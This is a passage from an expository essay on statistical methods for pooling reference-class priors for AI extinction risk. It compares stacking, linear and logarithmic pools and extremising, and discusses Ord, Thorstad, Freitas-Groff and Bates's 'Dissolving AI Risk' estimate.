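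Model averaging and stacking can weight the same models very differently. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs for each of three tasks, predicting US counties' yearly losses from hurricanes, from inland floods and from wildfires. They used 20 counties to set the weights and 10 to test the predictions. Model averaging put at least 99.8% of the weight on a single program in every task, while their version of stacking split it mainly between two. For hurricanes, stacking gave practically no weight to the program that dominated under model averaging.

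However, the predictions were about equally accurate. Stacking did slightly better on wildfires, slightly worse on hurricanes and the same on floods. The experiments show that with 20 observations a method can put almost all the weight on one model even when a quite different mixture would have predicted just as well. Bhide and colleagues say the experiments do not show that the stacked weights reflect the true uncertainty.

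Stacking cannot be applied directly to AI catastrophe, because no catastrophe has been observed so far. Stacking chooses the weights that best predict the data, and when every year has been quiet, it puts all the weight on the model with the lowest hazard. In the running example, known extinction threats would get all the weight after a single quiet year, and the prior would fall from 3.55% to 0.0054%. Model averaging at least treats one quiet year as weak evidence. Yao and colleagues also found that stacking is unstable in very small samples.

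Forecasters could instead stack their models using events that do happen, such as incidents, test results and new regulations. Each default would then have to produce many forecasts that someone could score. Success at predicting ordinary incidents might not carry over to catastrophes, however. The same doubt applies to testing rival classes on smaller disasters and to forecasters' track records.

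Yao and colleagues would ideally build one larger model that includes the separate models as special cases, instead of choosing between them. A simple version for AI would replace the three fixed rates with a continuous range of hazards, as Ord does. The forecaster would no longer have to assume that one of three numbers is exactly right, but would still have to decide how likely each part of the range is before seeing any data.

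## Why the most pessimistic class dominates an average

Whether the weights come from judgement or from evidence, the usual way to combine the classes is to multiply each rate by its weight and add up the results:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Statisticians call this weighted mean a *linear pool*. The 3.55% prior from three equally weighted classes is an example. A linear pool is easy to calculate, but the class with the highest rate often accounts for most of the result, even when that class has little weight.

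Suppose a forecaster is choosing between a default of 50% and a default of 0.1%, and gives 90% of the weight to the lower one. The pool is:

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 5% + 0.09% = 5.09%

The 50% default has a tenth of the weight and supplies 98% of the total. This tendency is called *tail dominance*, and it makes the pool much more sensitive to some inputs than to others:

| Change | New pool |
|---|---|
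| None | 5.09% |
| Cut the low default from 0.1% to zero | 5.00% |
| Raise the low default tenfold, to 1% | 5.90% |
| Halve the high default, to 25% | 2.59% |
| Halve the weight on the high default, to 5% | 2.60% |

A class's share of the pool, wᵢpᵢ/p, measures how sensitive the pool is to that class's rate. Raising the 50% default to 55% would raise the pool by 9.8% of its value, but the same proportional increase in the 0.1% default would raise it by only about 0.2%. The forecaster would therefore learn little about the pool by refining the lower figure, and more by asking whether the higher one should have a weight of 10% or 5%.

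### The effect on the running example

With equal weights, the class of more capable species contributes about 2.23 percentage points of the 3.55% prior, or 63%. Threatening inventions contribute 37%, and known extinction threats about 0.05%.

Known threats still matter, but only because they take up a third of the weight, which dilutes the other two classes. Multiplying their rate by ten would raise the prior to only 3.56%, and setting it to zero would change the prior even less. Dropping the class and dividing its weight between the other two would raise the prior to 5.3%.

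The most pessimistic class dominates this average only mildly because the rates for species and inventions are similar. A forecaster who treated humanity like the megafauna, by using 50% for the species class, would get a prior of 18%, and the species class would account for 93% of it.

The same thing happens within the species class. If all seventeen of its figures had equal weight, the four that treat humans as the only relevant newcomer would supply about half of the combined prior.

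### Averages of rival earthquake models

Seismologists have the same problem when they combine rival models of earthquake hazard. They arrange the models as branches of a "logic tree", give each branch a weight and average the results. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which covers the United States, warns that outlier branches can dominate this average. It maps the ratio of mean to median hazard to help readers notice when this happens.

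The same comparison of mean and median works for reference classes. In the pool of 50% and 0.1%, the mean is 51 times the weighted median, so a minority view accounts for nearly all of the mean. In the running example, the mean of 3.55% is slightly below the median of 3.94%.

Seismologists disagree about whether the mean is the right summary of rival hazard models. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, explain the dispute with five biased coins, whose chances of landing heads range from 30% to 80%. If someone picks a coin at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used for every toss, heads will come up at that coin's own rate, which isn't 54% for any of the five. Marzocchi and colleagues think rival hazard models are like the second case, so they prefer to report the whole distribution.

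Rival defaults for AI also seem more like the second case. Reporting the separate rates is therefore useful, because a mean of 5.09% could come from two defaults that are far apart or from two that are both close to 5%. But the mean is still the right probability for a single event if the weights are probabilities. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 50% cannot consistently put the overall risk at 0.1%.

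### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A similar effect arises when a forecaster has only one estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

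A reader who allows for a flaw in a report's argument is taking a linear pool of the published risk and the risk if the argument is flawed. Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion, and the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the reader's estimate, which should be about a thousand times the report's.

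A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Serious errors also occur in the physical sciences. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using physics that did not yet include radioactive heating.

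The paper's main examples are particle accelerators. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in the United States, put the risk of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

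The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety argument ignored the selection effect on survivors. Their corrected limit on the risk, which drew partly on a different analysis, was lower than the earlier figure, at less than one in a trillion a year.

That example also shows that the argument's weak point is the value of P(X|not A). A flawed proof that a machine is safe does not give the machine a way to destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that P(X|not A) is the hardest term to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculate that keeping expected deaths below 1,000 would require it to be under 0.15%, even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000. They think such a low value needs a substantial argument, which seems reasonable. But a forecaster still needs a prior for what happens if the safety argument fails, and choosing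 one brings back the reference class problem.

For AI, the adjustment matters most to an estimate based only on known extinction threats. If there is a 1% chance that this class is a bad guide, and the risk would be 10% in that case, the estimate rises from 0.0054% to about 0.105%, nearly twentyfold. The same adjustment raises the species rate only from 6.69% to 6.72%. Applying it to all three classes would raise the equally weighted prior only from 3.55% to 3.61%, because including species and inventions in the average already accounts for the chance that known threats are a bad guide.

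Ord and colleagues also explain that a very low estimate is more credible when several independent arguments support it. In a later safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge. They added that any black holes that both survived and lost their charge would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers cases in which the previous ones fail. If three independent arguments each had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be only 0.1%.

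A sceptic about AI risk could try the same approach, but their arguments would have to be independent. If the arguments all assumed that AI systems will have no goals of their own, an error in that assumption could defeat all of them.

### From probabilities to stakes

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, extends this reasoning to the value of the future. He argues that we cannot conclude from a model with 99% of the weight that the expected stakes are low, because another model with 1% may imply stakes high enough to outweigh everything else. Ruling out high stakes requires showing that every such model is either vanishingly unlikely or cancelled out by an opposite possibility.

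The most pessimistic class has a more limited effect on a prior, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A class with 1% of the weight can add at most one percentage point to a linear pool, however high its rate. It could still supply nearly all of the pooled probability if the other classes had very low rates, but it could not turn a low prior into a high one. Stakes have no such limit, so a class with a weight of one in a billion could dominate an expected value calculation.

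### Inventing a dire class

When a pool depends this much on its highest member, anyone can raise it by adding a more pessimistic class. In the running example, adding a fourth class with a rate of 100% and weighting all four equally would raise the prior from 3.55% to 27.7%. An optimist would then have to add about 27 classes with a rate of zero to bring it back to 3.55%.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, makes this kind of objection to Chappell, calling it the naming game and comparing it with a standard reply to Pascal's wager. The wager is the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, and the reply is that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad's example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, under which everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The right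 response is that this hypothesis is extremely implausible, so answering it with a cheerful one would be pointless.

Some invented classes are easy to exclude. A class such as "newcomers that wiped out everyone already there" has a rate of 100% by definition, and nobody can tell whether AI belongs to it until the outcome is known. A usable class needs a membership rule that a forecaster can apply beforehand, such as "newcomers with greater general intelligence". The species class meets this condition, and its record includes humans as well as great apes that did little harm.

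Ord and colleagues address a similar worry, that their argument would forbid dropping a pencil because nobody can prove it's safe. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works less well for AI, because people have proposed ways that building it could cause extinction but few ways that not building it could.

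### Do the weights have to be earned?

Thorstad replies more broadly that a dire hypothesis deserves significant weight only if someone argues for it. Most of the countless strong claims about the distant future are incompatible with one another. Their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so most must be extremely improbable. Thorstad would give the time of carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and thinks it is a mistake to treat 1% as a modest default for any claim that someone takes seriously.

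This is a good answer to arbitrary inventions. Its implications for the three classes are less clear, because "AI will turn out like asteroids and supernovae" also needs support. In a comment on Thorstad's post, Chappell objects that people reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so neither side can treat its own prior as correct until the other proves otherwise. The sceptics and concerned participants in the 2023 study disagreed in much the same way about which claim was extraordinary.

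Several moderate doubts can also combine to produce a small weight. Thorstad breaks down one optimistic view of the long-term future, in which extinction risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The versions that imply enormous value require the risk to fall by several orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Someone could find each part fairly plausible and still give the whole view a small weight, because every part has to be true.

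A sceptic could break down the species comparison in the same way. It might apply only if AI pursues its own goals, gains a decisive advantage over humans and escapes correction. If each condition had a 20% chance given the ones before it, the comparison would get a weight of 0.8%. Worried researchers would dispute the 20% figures. They could also point out that AI might be dangerous without meeting all three conditions, so the remaining 99.2% of the weight should not automatically go to a default estimate near zero.

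### Do extreme defaults deserve less weight?

Another reply is to give classes with higher rates less weight. At the limit, each weight would be inversely proportional to the class's rate, and every class would contribute equally to the pool. In the running example, known threats would get 99.8% of the weight and species less than 0.1%, for a prior of 0.016%. The most optimistic class would then determine the prior, which is no less arbitrary than letting the most pessimistic one do so.

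"Extreme" is also ambiguous here. If it means far from an even chance, 0.0054% is much more extreme than 6.69%, since the odds are about 1 to 18,500 rather than 1 to 14. If it means a large departure from how the world usually works, a high extinction rate is more extreme. A forecaster who wants to discount extreme defaults should say which meaning applies and why those classes deserve a discount beyond their existing weights. Otherwise it is simpler to adjust the weights directly, or to use another pooling rule, such as averaging odds, that gives the highest rate less influence.

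Some people suspect that any worry based on a small weight is a "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss overrides everything else. Freitas-Groff thinks his reference classes show that AI risk is not such a case, though he also says that most of them do not support a chance of doom above 50%. His range for extinction by 2070 starts at about 1 in 10,000. That is about ten times the highest threshold Thorstad mentions among those theorists have proposed for ignoring a risk, which is around 1 in 100,000 and comes from the Marquis de Condorcet.

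### What a confident optimist has to justify

A linear pool is always at least as high as any one class's weight multiplied by its rate. To keep the prior at or below a target t, a forecaster therefore has to give a class with rate h a weight of no more than t/h. For a prior of 0.12%, the maximum weight is 1.8% on the species rate of 6.69% and 0.24% on a 50% default, even if every other class has a rate of zero.

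An optimist who wants such a low prior therefore has to explain why the species comparison deserves less than 2% of the weight. Arguing that inventions or asteroids are better comparisons would justify giving species a minority of the weight, but a minority could still be 20%, and the prior would then be at least 1.3%.

A low final estimate can also come from evidence considered after the prior is set. The median sceptic's 0.12% was an overall judgement about a different outcome, by 2100, and it took account of arguments specific to AI. Someone could accept the 3.55% prior and still reach 0.12% if the evidence were about 30 times more probable without a catastrophe than with one. They would then have to defend that likelihood ratio instead of a small weight.

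Assigning a very small probability isn't necessarily overconfident either. A commenter on Chappell's post argued that someone who gives a 10% chance to an immensely long human future must also think that, if humanity survives to some distant century, extinction in that century is extremely unlikely. The commenter later withdrew this as an objection, because the risk needs to fall only in proportion to the number of centuries survived, which is not implausible. How a question is framed still affects how confident an answer sounds. A prior of 3.55% over fifty years sounds cautious, but at a constant risk it implies 99.93% confidence that there will be no catastrophe in any given year.

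### Very high priors

By the same arithmetic, a pessimist who wants a prior near 100% has to give almost no weight to any class with a low rate. The table shows the largest weight each default can have if the rest goes to a rate of 0% or 100%, whichever best suits the target.

| Target prior | 50% default | 6.69% default | 0.1% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.5% | No limit |
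| At most 1% | 2% | 14.9% | No limit |
| At least 90% | 20% | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| At least 99% | 2% | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument lower a very high estimate just as they raise a very low one. Suppose a forecaster's default probability of catastrophe is 99%, but they give 10% weight to a default of 0.1%. The prior falls to 89%, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to 11%, and 92% of that chance comes from the low default.

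Estimates near the middle are much less sensitive to disagreement. A forecaster with a default of 50% who gives 10% of the weight to 0.1% ends up at 45%. A forecaster with a default of 0.1% who gives the same weight to 50% ends up at 5.09%, about fifty times the default. This asymmetry is real, but it exists because one forecaster starts close to zero and the other starts far from both ends.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes an article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that reverses the usual approach. It starts by assuming that powerful AI systems will destroy humanity, then considers how humanity might be saved. This may be a useful way to look for escapes, but it does not by itself justify a high prior. A forecaster with a prior of at least 99% would have to give the record of threatening inventions a weight of about 1% or less.

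## Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The main alternative to the linear pool is the *logarithmic pool*, which takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds and turns it back into a probability:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

p = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

Here oᵢ is the odds from class i and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights on three classes, the forecaster multiplies the three odds and takes the cube root. In the running example, the odds are about 0.072, 0.041 and 0.000054, and the cube root of their product is 0.0054. The logarithmic pool is therefore 0.54%, compared with 3.55% for the linear pool.

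The formula uses odds because geometric means of probabilities may not add up to 100%. If two sources put the chance of rain at 10% and 90%, the geometric mean is 30% for rain and also 30% for no rain. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50% for each.

Nearly all of the gap between the logarithmic pool's 0.54% and the linear pool's 3.55% comes from the class of known extinction threats. Without that class, the linear pool is 5.3% and the logarithmic pool is 5.1%. In the logarithmic pool, multiplying any one class's odds by ten multiplies the pooled odds by about 2.15. If the rate for known threats were ten times higher, the logarithmic pool would rise from 0.54% to 1.15%, while the linear pool would barely move.

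The logarithmic pool removes tail dominance, but it gives low estimates much more influence. A forecaster who puts 10% of the weight on a default of 50% and the rest on 0.1% gets 5.09% from the linear pool and 0.2% from the logarithmic one. The logarithmic result also depends substantially on whether the rate for known threats is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000.

### Freitas-Groff's two totals

Freitas-Groff calculated both kinds of average across his classes for human extinction caused by superhuman AI:

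| Period | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| First ten years | 1.04% | 0.0071% |
| First fifty years | 3.75% | 0.032% |
| Per event | 4.98% | 0.13% |

The fifty-year figures, about 0.03% and 4%, differ by a factor of more than 100. They are the ends of the range of averages he reports for extinction by 2070, so that range reflects a choice of formula rather than a disagreement about the data.

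His geometric total is far below 0.54%, mainly because he also used geometric means within each class. This lowers the species rate from 6.69% to 0.52% and the rate for known threats from 0.0054% to 0.00037%. With these class means, the logarithmic pool in the running example falls to 0.08%.

A single zero makes a geometric mean zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and treats it as an advantage when each member of a group should be able to block an outcome. It is a drawback for a prior, because a rate of zero often just means the record is too short to contain a rare event.

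Freitas-Groff replaces a zero with the smallest non-zero figure in the class. This is reasonable, but the choice of replacement can determine the answer. Suppose the rate for known threats had been zero. Replacing it with one in a million would give a logarithmic pool of 0.14%, and replacing it with one in a billion would give 0.014%. The linear pool would be about 3.54% with either replacement or with the zero left in.

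One of his other geometric means looks like a mistake. For the share of human resources under AI control, he gets 0.8% over ten years, 25.8% over fifty years and 3.3% eventually. The 25.8% is also the upper end of his published range of averages for takeover, so that range is probably unreliable.

### What each pool preserves

Suppose the forecaster now learns something about AI that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not, whichever class is the right comparison. The forecaster could update each class's probability and then pool the results, or pool the probabilities first and then update.

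| Order | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 26.9% | 5.1% |
| Update, then pool | 23.6% | 5.1% |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether you update on new evidence before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984), Genest showed that, under certain regularity conditions, it is the only pool with this property.

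The linear pool's inconsistency is less serious than it looks. It arises because the forecaster kept the weights equal after seeing the evidence, and someone who thinks of the weights as probabilities should update them. Catastrophe is most probable under the species class, so the evidence is too, and Bayesian model averaging would increase that class's weight. The new weights are 40.5% for species, 34.2% for inventions and 25.3% for known threats, which make the linear pool 26.9% in either order.

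The logarithmic pool has a different inconsistency, which appears when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose two sources both give a 10% chance of catastrophe. One divides it into 9% for extinction and 1% for a lesser collapse, and the other does the reverse. The logarithmic pool of the three outcomes gives about 3.1% each for extinction and collapse, for a total of 6.25%, although both sources gave 10%. The linear pool gives 5% for each and 10% in total. A forecaster who uses the logarithmic pool can therefore change the estimated risk by splitting catastrophe into more categories.

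According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can satisfy both requirements. The paper adds that the statistician Dennis Lindley, and Genest and Zidek, objected to judging pools by such tests. They argued that a pooled distribution need not behave like one person's belief, because it isn't one. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, were mainly concerned with groups of experts. Their argument is a good defence of pooling in that setting, but it is weaker here because a forecaster who pools reference classes wants a prior that one person can hold.

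Other results favour the linear pool. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that it is the only rule that meets two conditions when there are more than two possible states of the world:

- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the sources give to that event.
- If all the sources agree on everything, the pool agrees with them.

The first condition prevents the manipulation by categories described above, but Dietrich and List doubt that it makes sense for artificial combinations such as "snow or wind", where the sources' separate views on snow and on wind seem relevant. They conclude that fairness to the sources can justify linear pooling but the goal of using evidence well cannot. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They consider the linear pool the most appropriate way to form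 a consensus prior because, unlike other rules, it preserves agreement among the sources about what the evidence supports.

### Sevilla's case for averaging odds

Jaime Sevilla, who helped devise the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default way to combine forecasts. He bases this partly on external Bayesianity, but gives more weight to evidence that the geometric mean makes forecasts more accurate.

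He also argues that the linear pool wastes information. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an event at 10%, and a better-informed one puts it at 0.1%. The linear pool is about 5%. If the second expert had said 0.01%, the linear pool would still be about 5%, while the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%. The argument is persuasive when the second expert knows more, but in that case the forecaster should give that expert more weight under either rule.

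The main empirical study is by Satopää and colleagues (2014), who combined about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 questions on geopolitics. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean of probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites this study for the claim that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real data, and suggests this may be because it gives more weight to low probabilities.

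A later comparison used 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error, where lower is better. The arithmetic mean scored 0.138 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered these scores to 0.122 and 0.116, so weighting mattered more than the choice between the two means. An older experiment on trivia questions found little difference between the means, but its answers ranged only from 5% to 95%, where the two are usually close.

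It is unclear how well this evidence applies to reference classes. The Metaculus forecasts ran from 1% to 99%, so the comparison included no input as extreme as 0.0054%. Critics also point out that the crowds in these studies were often underconfident. When every input is below 50%, the logarithmic pool is never higher than the linear one, so it may have done well only because its forecasts were more extreme.

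The choice can also depend on which errors matter most. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a correspondence, proved by Neyman and Roughgarden, between pools and the rules used to score forecasts. The linear pool corresponds to squared error, which hardly distinguishes 1% from 0.01%. The logarithmic pool corresponds to the log score, which heavily penalises a forecaster for giving 0.01% to something that then happens. This correspondence does not settle which pool to use for extinction risk, though it might seem to favour the logarithmic pool. In the Metaculus comparison, the geometric mean of odds did better on both scores.

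### Extremising

The best simple method in the study by Satopää and colleagues then *extremised* the pooled forecast, pushing it away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. For example, if a crowd's pooled forecast is 80%, or odds of 4, a power of 1.5 gives odds of 8, or 89%.

The usual justification is that each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the available information. If ten people have different reasons to think something is likely, together they have more reason to believe it than any of them has alone. But the right power depends on the crowd. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the log score worse, while a power of 1.5 did best in a test on more recent questions. Someone who chooses the power after seeing the outcomes can nearly always find one that helps.

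Extremising can greatly lower a small probability. In the running example, a power of 1.5 would lower the logarithmic pool from 0.54% to 0.04%, and a power of 2.5 would lower it to about 0.0002%.

These reductions depend on treating 50% as the neutral starting point, which makes little sense for human extinction. Suppose someone with no special information would say 0.1%. The pooled odds are then about 5.4 times the neutral odds, and extremising with a power of 1.5 should increase that ratio to about 12.6. The prior would rise to 1.2% instead of falling to 0.04%. Sevilla would not extremise when one person is combining predictions from different approaches, as a forecaster with several reference classes does.

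### Rival hypotheses and noisy reports

Elkin and Pettigrew say in *Opinion Pooling* (2024) that no single strategy works for every occasion. The choice of strategy for a prior depends largely on how the inputs relate to the truth.

If exactly one of several defaults is correct, and the weights are the probabilities that each is correct, the law of total probability requires the linear pool.

If a bag holds one coin that always lands heads and nine that always land tails, a coin drawn at random has a 10% chance of landing heads, which is the arithmetic mean of the ten coins' probabilities. The logarithmic pool gives no answer, because heads is impossible with one kind of coin and tails is impossible with the other. Sevilla accepts that the arithmetic mean is right for models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

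Even then, the forecaster has to average the right quantity. Ord gives the example of an institution whose yearly chance of failing is either 10% or 0.1%. Its expected lifespan is either 10 years or 1,000 years, for an average of 505. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 5.05%, which implies a lifespan of only about 20 years. A forecaster who wants a fifty-year prior should therefore average the fifty-year probabilities. With the hazards of 1% and 0.001% a year from the earlier model-averaging example, the result is 19.8%. Averaging the yearly hazards first and then projecting over fifty years gives 22.2%.

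The case for the logarithmic pool is stronger when the inputs are noisy estimates of the same quantity. Suppose the true odds are 1 to 100. One source overestimates them tenfold and reports 9.1%, while another underestimates them tenfold and reports 0.1%. The geometric mean of the odds cancels the errors and gives 1%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 4.6%, because the overestimate has more effect than the underestimate. This assumes errors are as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten.

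*Support for Geometric Pooling* gives a more formal version of the argument. It considers people who start with the same prior, privately learn different things, update, and then announce their conclusions. Under certain assumptions, geometric pooling gives the same result as a full Bayesian analysis of what they announced.

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling for opinions based on shared information, and multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them for opinions based on private information. Multiplying the odds in the running example would give about 1 in 6 million, which would be reasonable only if each class were independent evidence against an initial 50% chance of extinction.

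Sometimes no average of the forecasts gives the right answer. In another of Ord's examples, a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each says the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player with the king would have said zero. So the third player is certain to win, but every average of the two forecasts is 50%.

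### A headline that depended on the average

The choice of average changed the headline figure in a well-known estimate of AI risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), by Bates, who posts as Froolow, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step in a chain of events leading to catastrophe. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across those simulations.

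Bates argued that a low answer at any step makes the whole product small, however high the other answers are. Most simulated worlds were therefore fairly safe. About half had a risk below 3%, and around 5% had a risk of at least 50%.

For example, in a two-step chain where each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, as Bates would expect. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, the product of the two steps' average probabilities of 50%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 12.5%. Spreading out the answers does not lower the arithmetic mean when the computer draws each step independently, so the low headline figure depends on the choice of average.

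In the replies to *Dissolving AI Risk*, an FTX Foundation employee, writing in a personal capacity, calculated that the arithmetic mean of the same simulations was 9.65%. This mattered because Bates had entered the essay in a contest with prizes for changing the funder's estimates, and an estimate below 3% would have counted as a major change.

The employee also made an argument about betting. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, so someone using it would turn the bet down.

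Another reply pointed out that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.66%, to the overall risk, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

Bates answered that either average is only a summary and that the distribution matters more. Someone whose house might have been wired by a bad electrician should find out whether it was, since a safe house and a dangerous one call for different precautions. This is good advice, but it does not justify 1.6% as the overall probability. Bates had said that we probably live in a low-risk world, which treats the simulated worlds as possibilities, only one of which is real. The overall probability is then the arithmetic mean of the probabilities in those worlds.

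If we instead treat the survey answers as noisy opinions about the same steps, the geometric mean is easier to defend. The simulations would then describe disagreement among the respondents, and half of the simulations falling below 3% would not mean we have a 50% chance of living in a low-risk world.

Other replies objected to the chain itself. Whether answers are averaged as probabilities or as odds, a model in which every step has to happen tends to produce low estimates, especially if some respondents give cautious answers near 50% throughout. A model with many separate routes to catastrophe would tend to produce high ones.

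Bates's essay later won a third prize and Freitas-Groff's entry on reference classes won a second prize, according to Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

### Which description fits reference classes

Reference classes fit neither description exactly. It is unlikely that one of the three rates is exactly right for AI and the other two are irrelevant, but the rates are not noisy measurements of one quantity either. The rate for asteroids and similar dangers may be quite accurate for those dangers. The main doubt is whether AI resembles them, and more data on asteroids would do little to resolve it.

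This is closer to uncertainty between rival hypotheses, so the linear pool seems the better choice across classes. A forecaster who gives one-third weight to "AI is about as dangerous as a more capable species" cannot accept a prior of 0.54%, because that hypothesis alone contributes 2.2 percentage points. To defend 0.54%, the forecaster would have to say that the weights measure something other than the probability that each comparison is right.

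Within a class, it is less clear which average to use. Freitas-Groff's three counts of threatening inventions look like rough attempts to measure the same thing, which favours a geometric mean. His figures for more capable species differ for mixed reasons. The choice to count megafauna by species or by genus is partly a question of measurement, but the choice to treat humanity alone or any great ape as the relevant newcomer depends on rival assumptions.

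The employee who criticised Bates's average suggested a similar division of labour, with geometric means for pooling experts' estimates of a parameter and an arithmetic mean over the resulting distribution of risk. Applied to the running example with Freitas-Groff's class means and equal weights, the four possible combinations are:

| Within each class | Across classes | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Linear pool | 3.55% |
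| Geometric | Linear pool | 1.10% |
| Arithmetic | Logarithmic pool | 0.54% |
| Geometric | Logarithmic pool | 0.08% |

The highest prior is more than 40 times the lowest, although all four use the same figures. The argument from rival hypotheses supports the first two rows, which differ by a factor of about three. Most of that gap comes from the species class, so it depends on whether a forecaster sees the figures in that class as noisy measurements or rival assumptions.

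## When AI belongs to several classes at once

Linear and logarithmic pools both average the rates, so the prior always falls between the lowest and highest rates. That is reasonable if the classes are rival hypotheses and one of them is roughly right. But superhuman AI could belong to all three classes at once, as an invention, a more capable newcomer and a feared threat. The forecaster then wants the rate of catastrophe among things that belong to all three, but there are no past cases of those.

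The rate where classes overlap can be very different from the rate in each class. Two medicines might each harm 1% of the patients who take them, yet harm nearly everyone who takes both. If few patients take both, the separate rates don't reflect this danger, and averaging them gives 1%.

### Rules for choosing between classes

Reichenbach's rule of the narrowest class works when one class contains the other. In an example from Loui's *Computing Reference Classes* (2013), a forecaster has records of the New York Mets' home games and of those that Dwight Gooden pitched. If Gooden will pitch the next home game, the forecaster following the rule uses the second record, because the home games he pitched are a subset of all the Mets' home games.

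The rule could not be used to choose a class for Alfred at the rodeo, because neither of his two narrower classes contained the other. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (Kyburg, 2013) gives a similar case, in which 90% of Quakers are pacifists, 20% of Republicans are, and one person is both a Quaker and a Republican. Those rates allow the rate among Republican Quakers to be anything from 0 to 100%. According to *Evidential Probability* (Kyburg and Teng, 2001), Reichenbach thought the logician could only recommend gathering more data. For superhuman AI, that would mean building it and observing the outcome.

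Henry Kyburg, a philosopher, developed rules for settling such conflicts. He gives each class an interval instead of a single rate, and says that two intervals conflict if neither contains the other. Teng and Wheeler, in *Robustness of Evidential Probability*, list three rules, which a forecaster applies in this order:

1. *Richness*: if two statistics conflict, prefer one based on a full joint distribution to one based on only part of it.
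2. *Specificity*: if two statistics still conflict and one class contains the other, use the narrower class.
3. *Strength*: take the shortest interval that covers a group of the remaining statistics. The group must include every statistic that conflicts with one of its members.

Kyburg illustrates the idea behind richness with a room containing 100 balls, half of them black. Nine urns each hold four black balls and one white one, and a tenth urn holds the other 55 balls, 14 of which are black. If someone picks an urn at random and then a ball from it, the chance of a black ball is about 75%. The 50% rate for the whole room is correct but irrelevant, because any given ball in a small urn is more likely to be picked than one in the tenth urn.

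Richness and specificity do not help with the three classes in the running example, because nobody has a joint distribution for them and none of them contains another. If the forecaster treats the three means as exact, they all conflict, and the strength rule gives an interval from 0.0054% to 6.69%.

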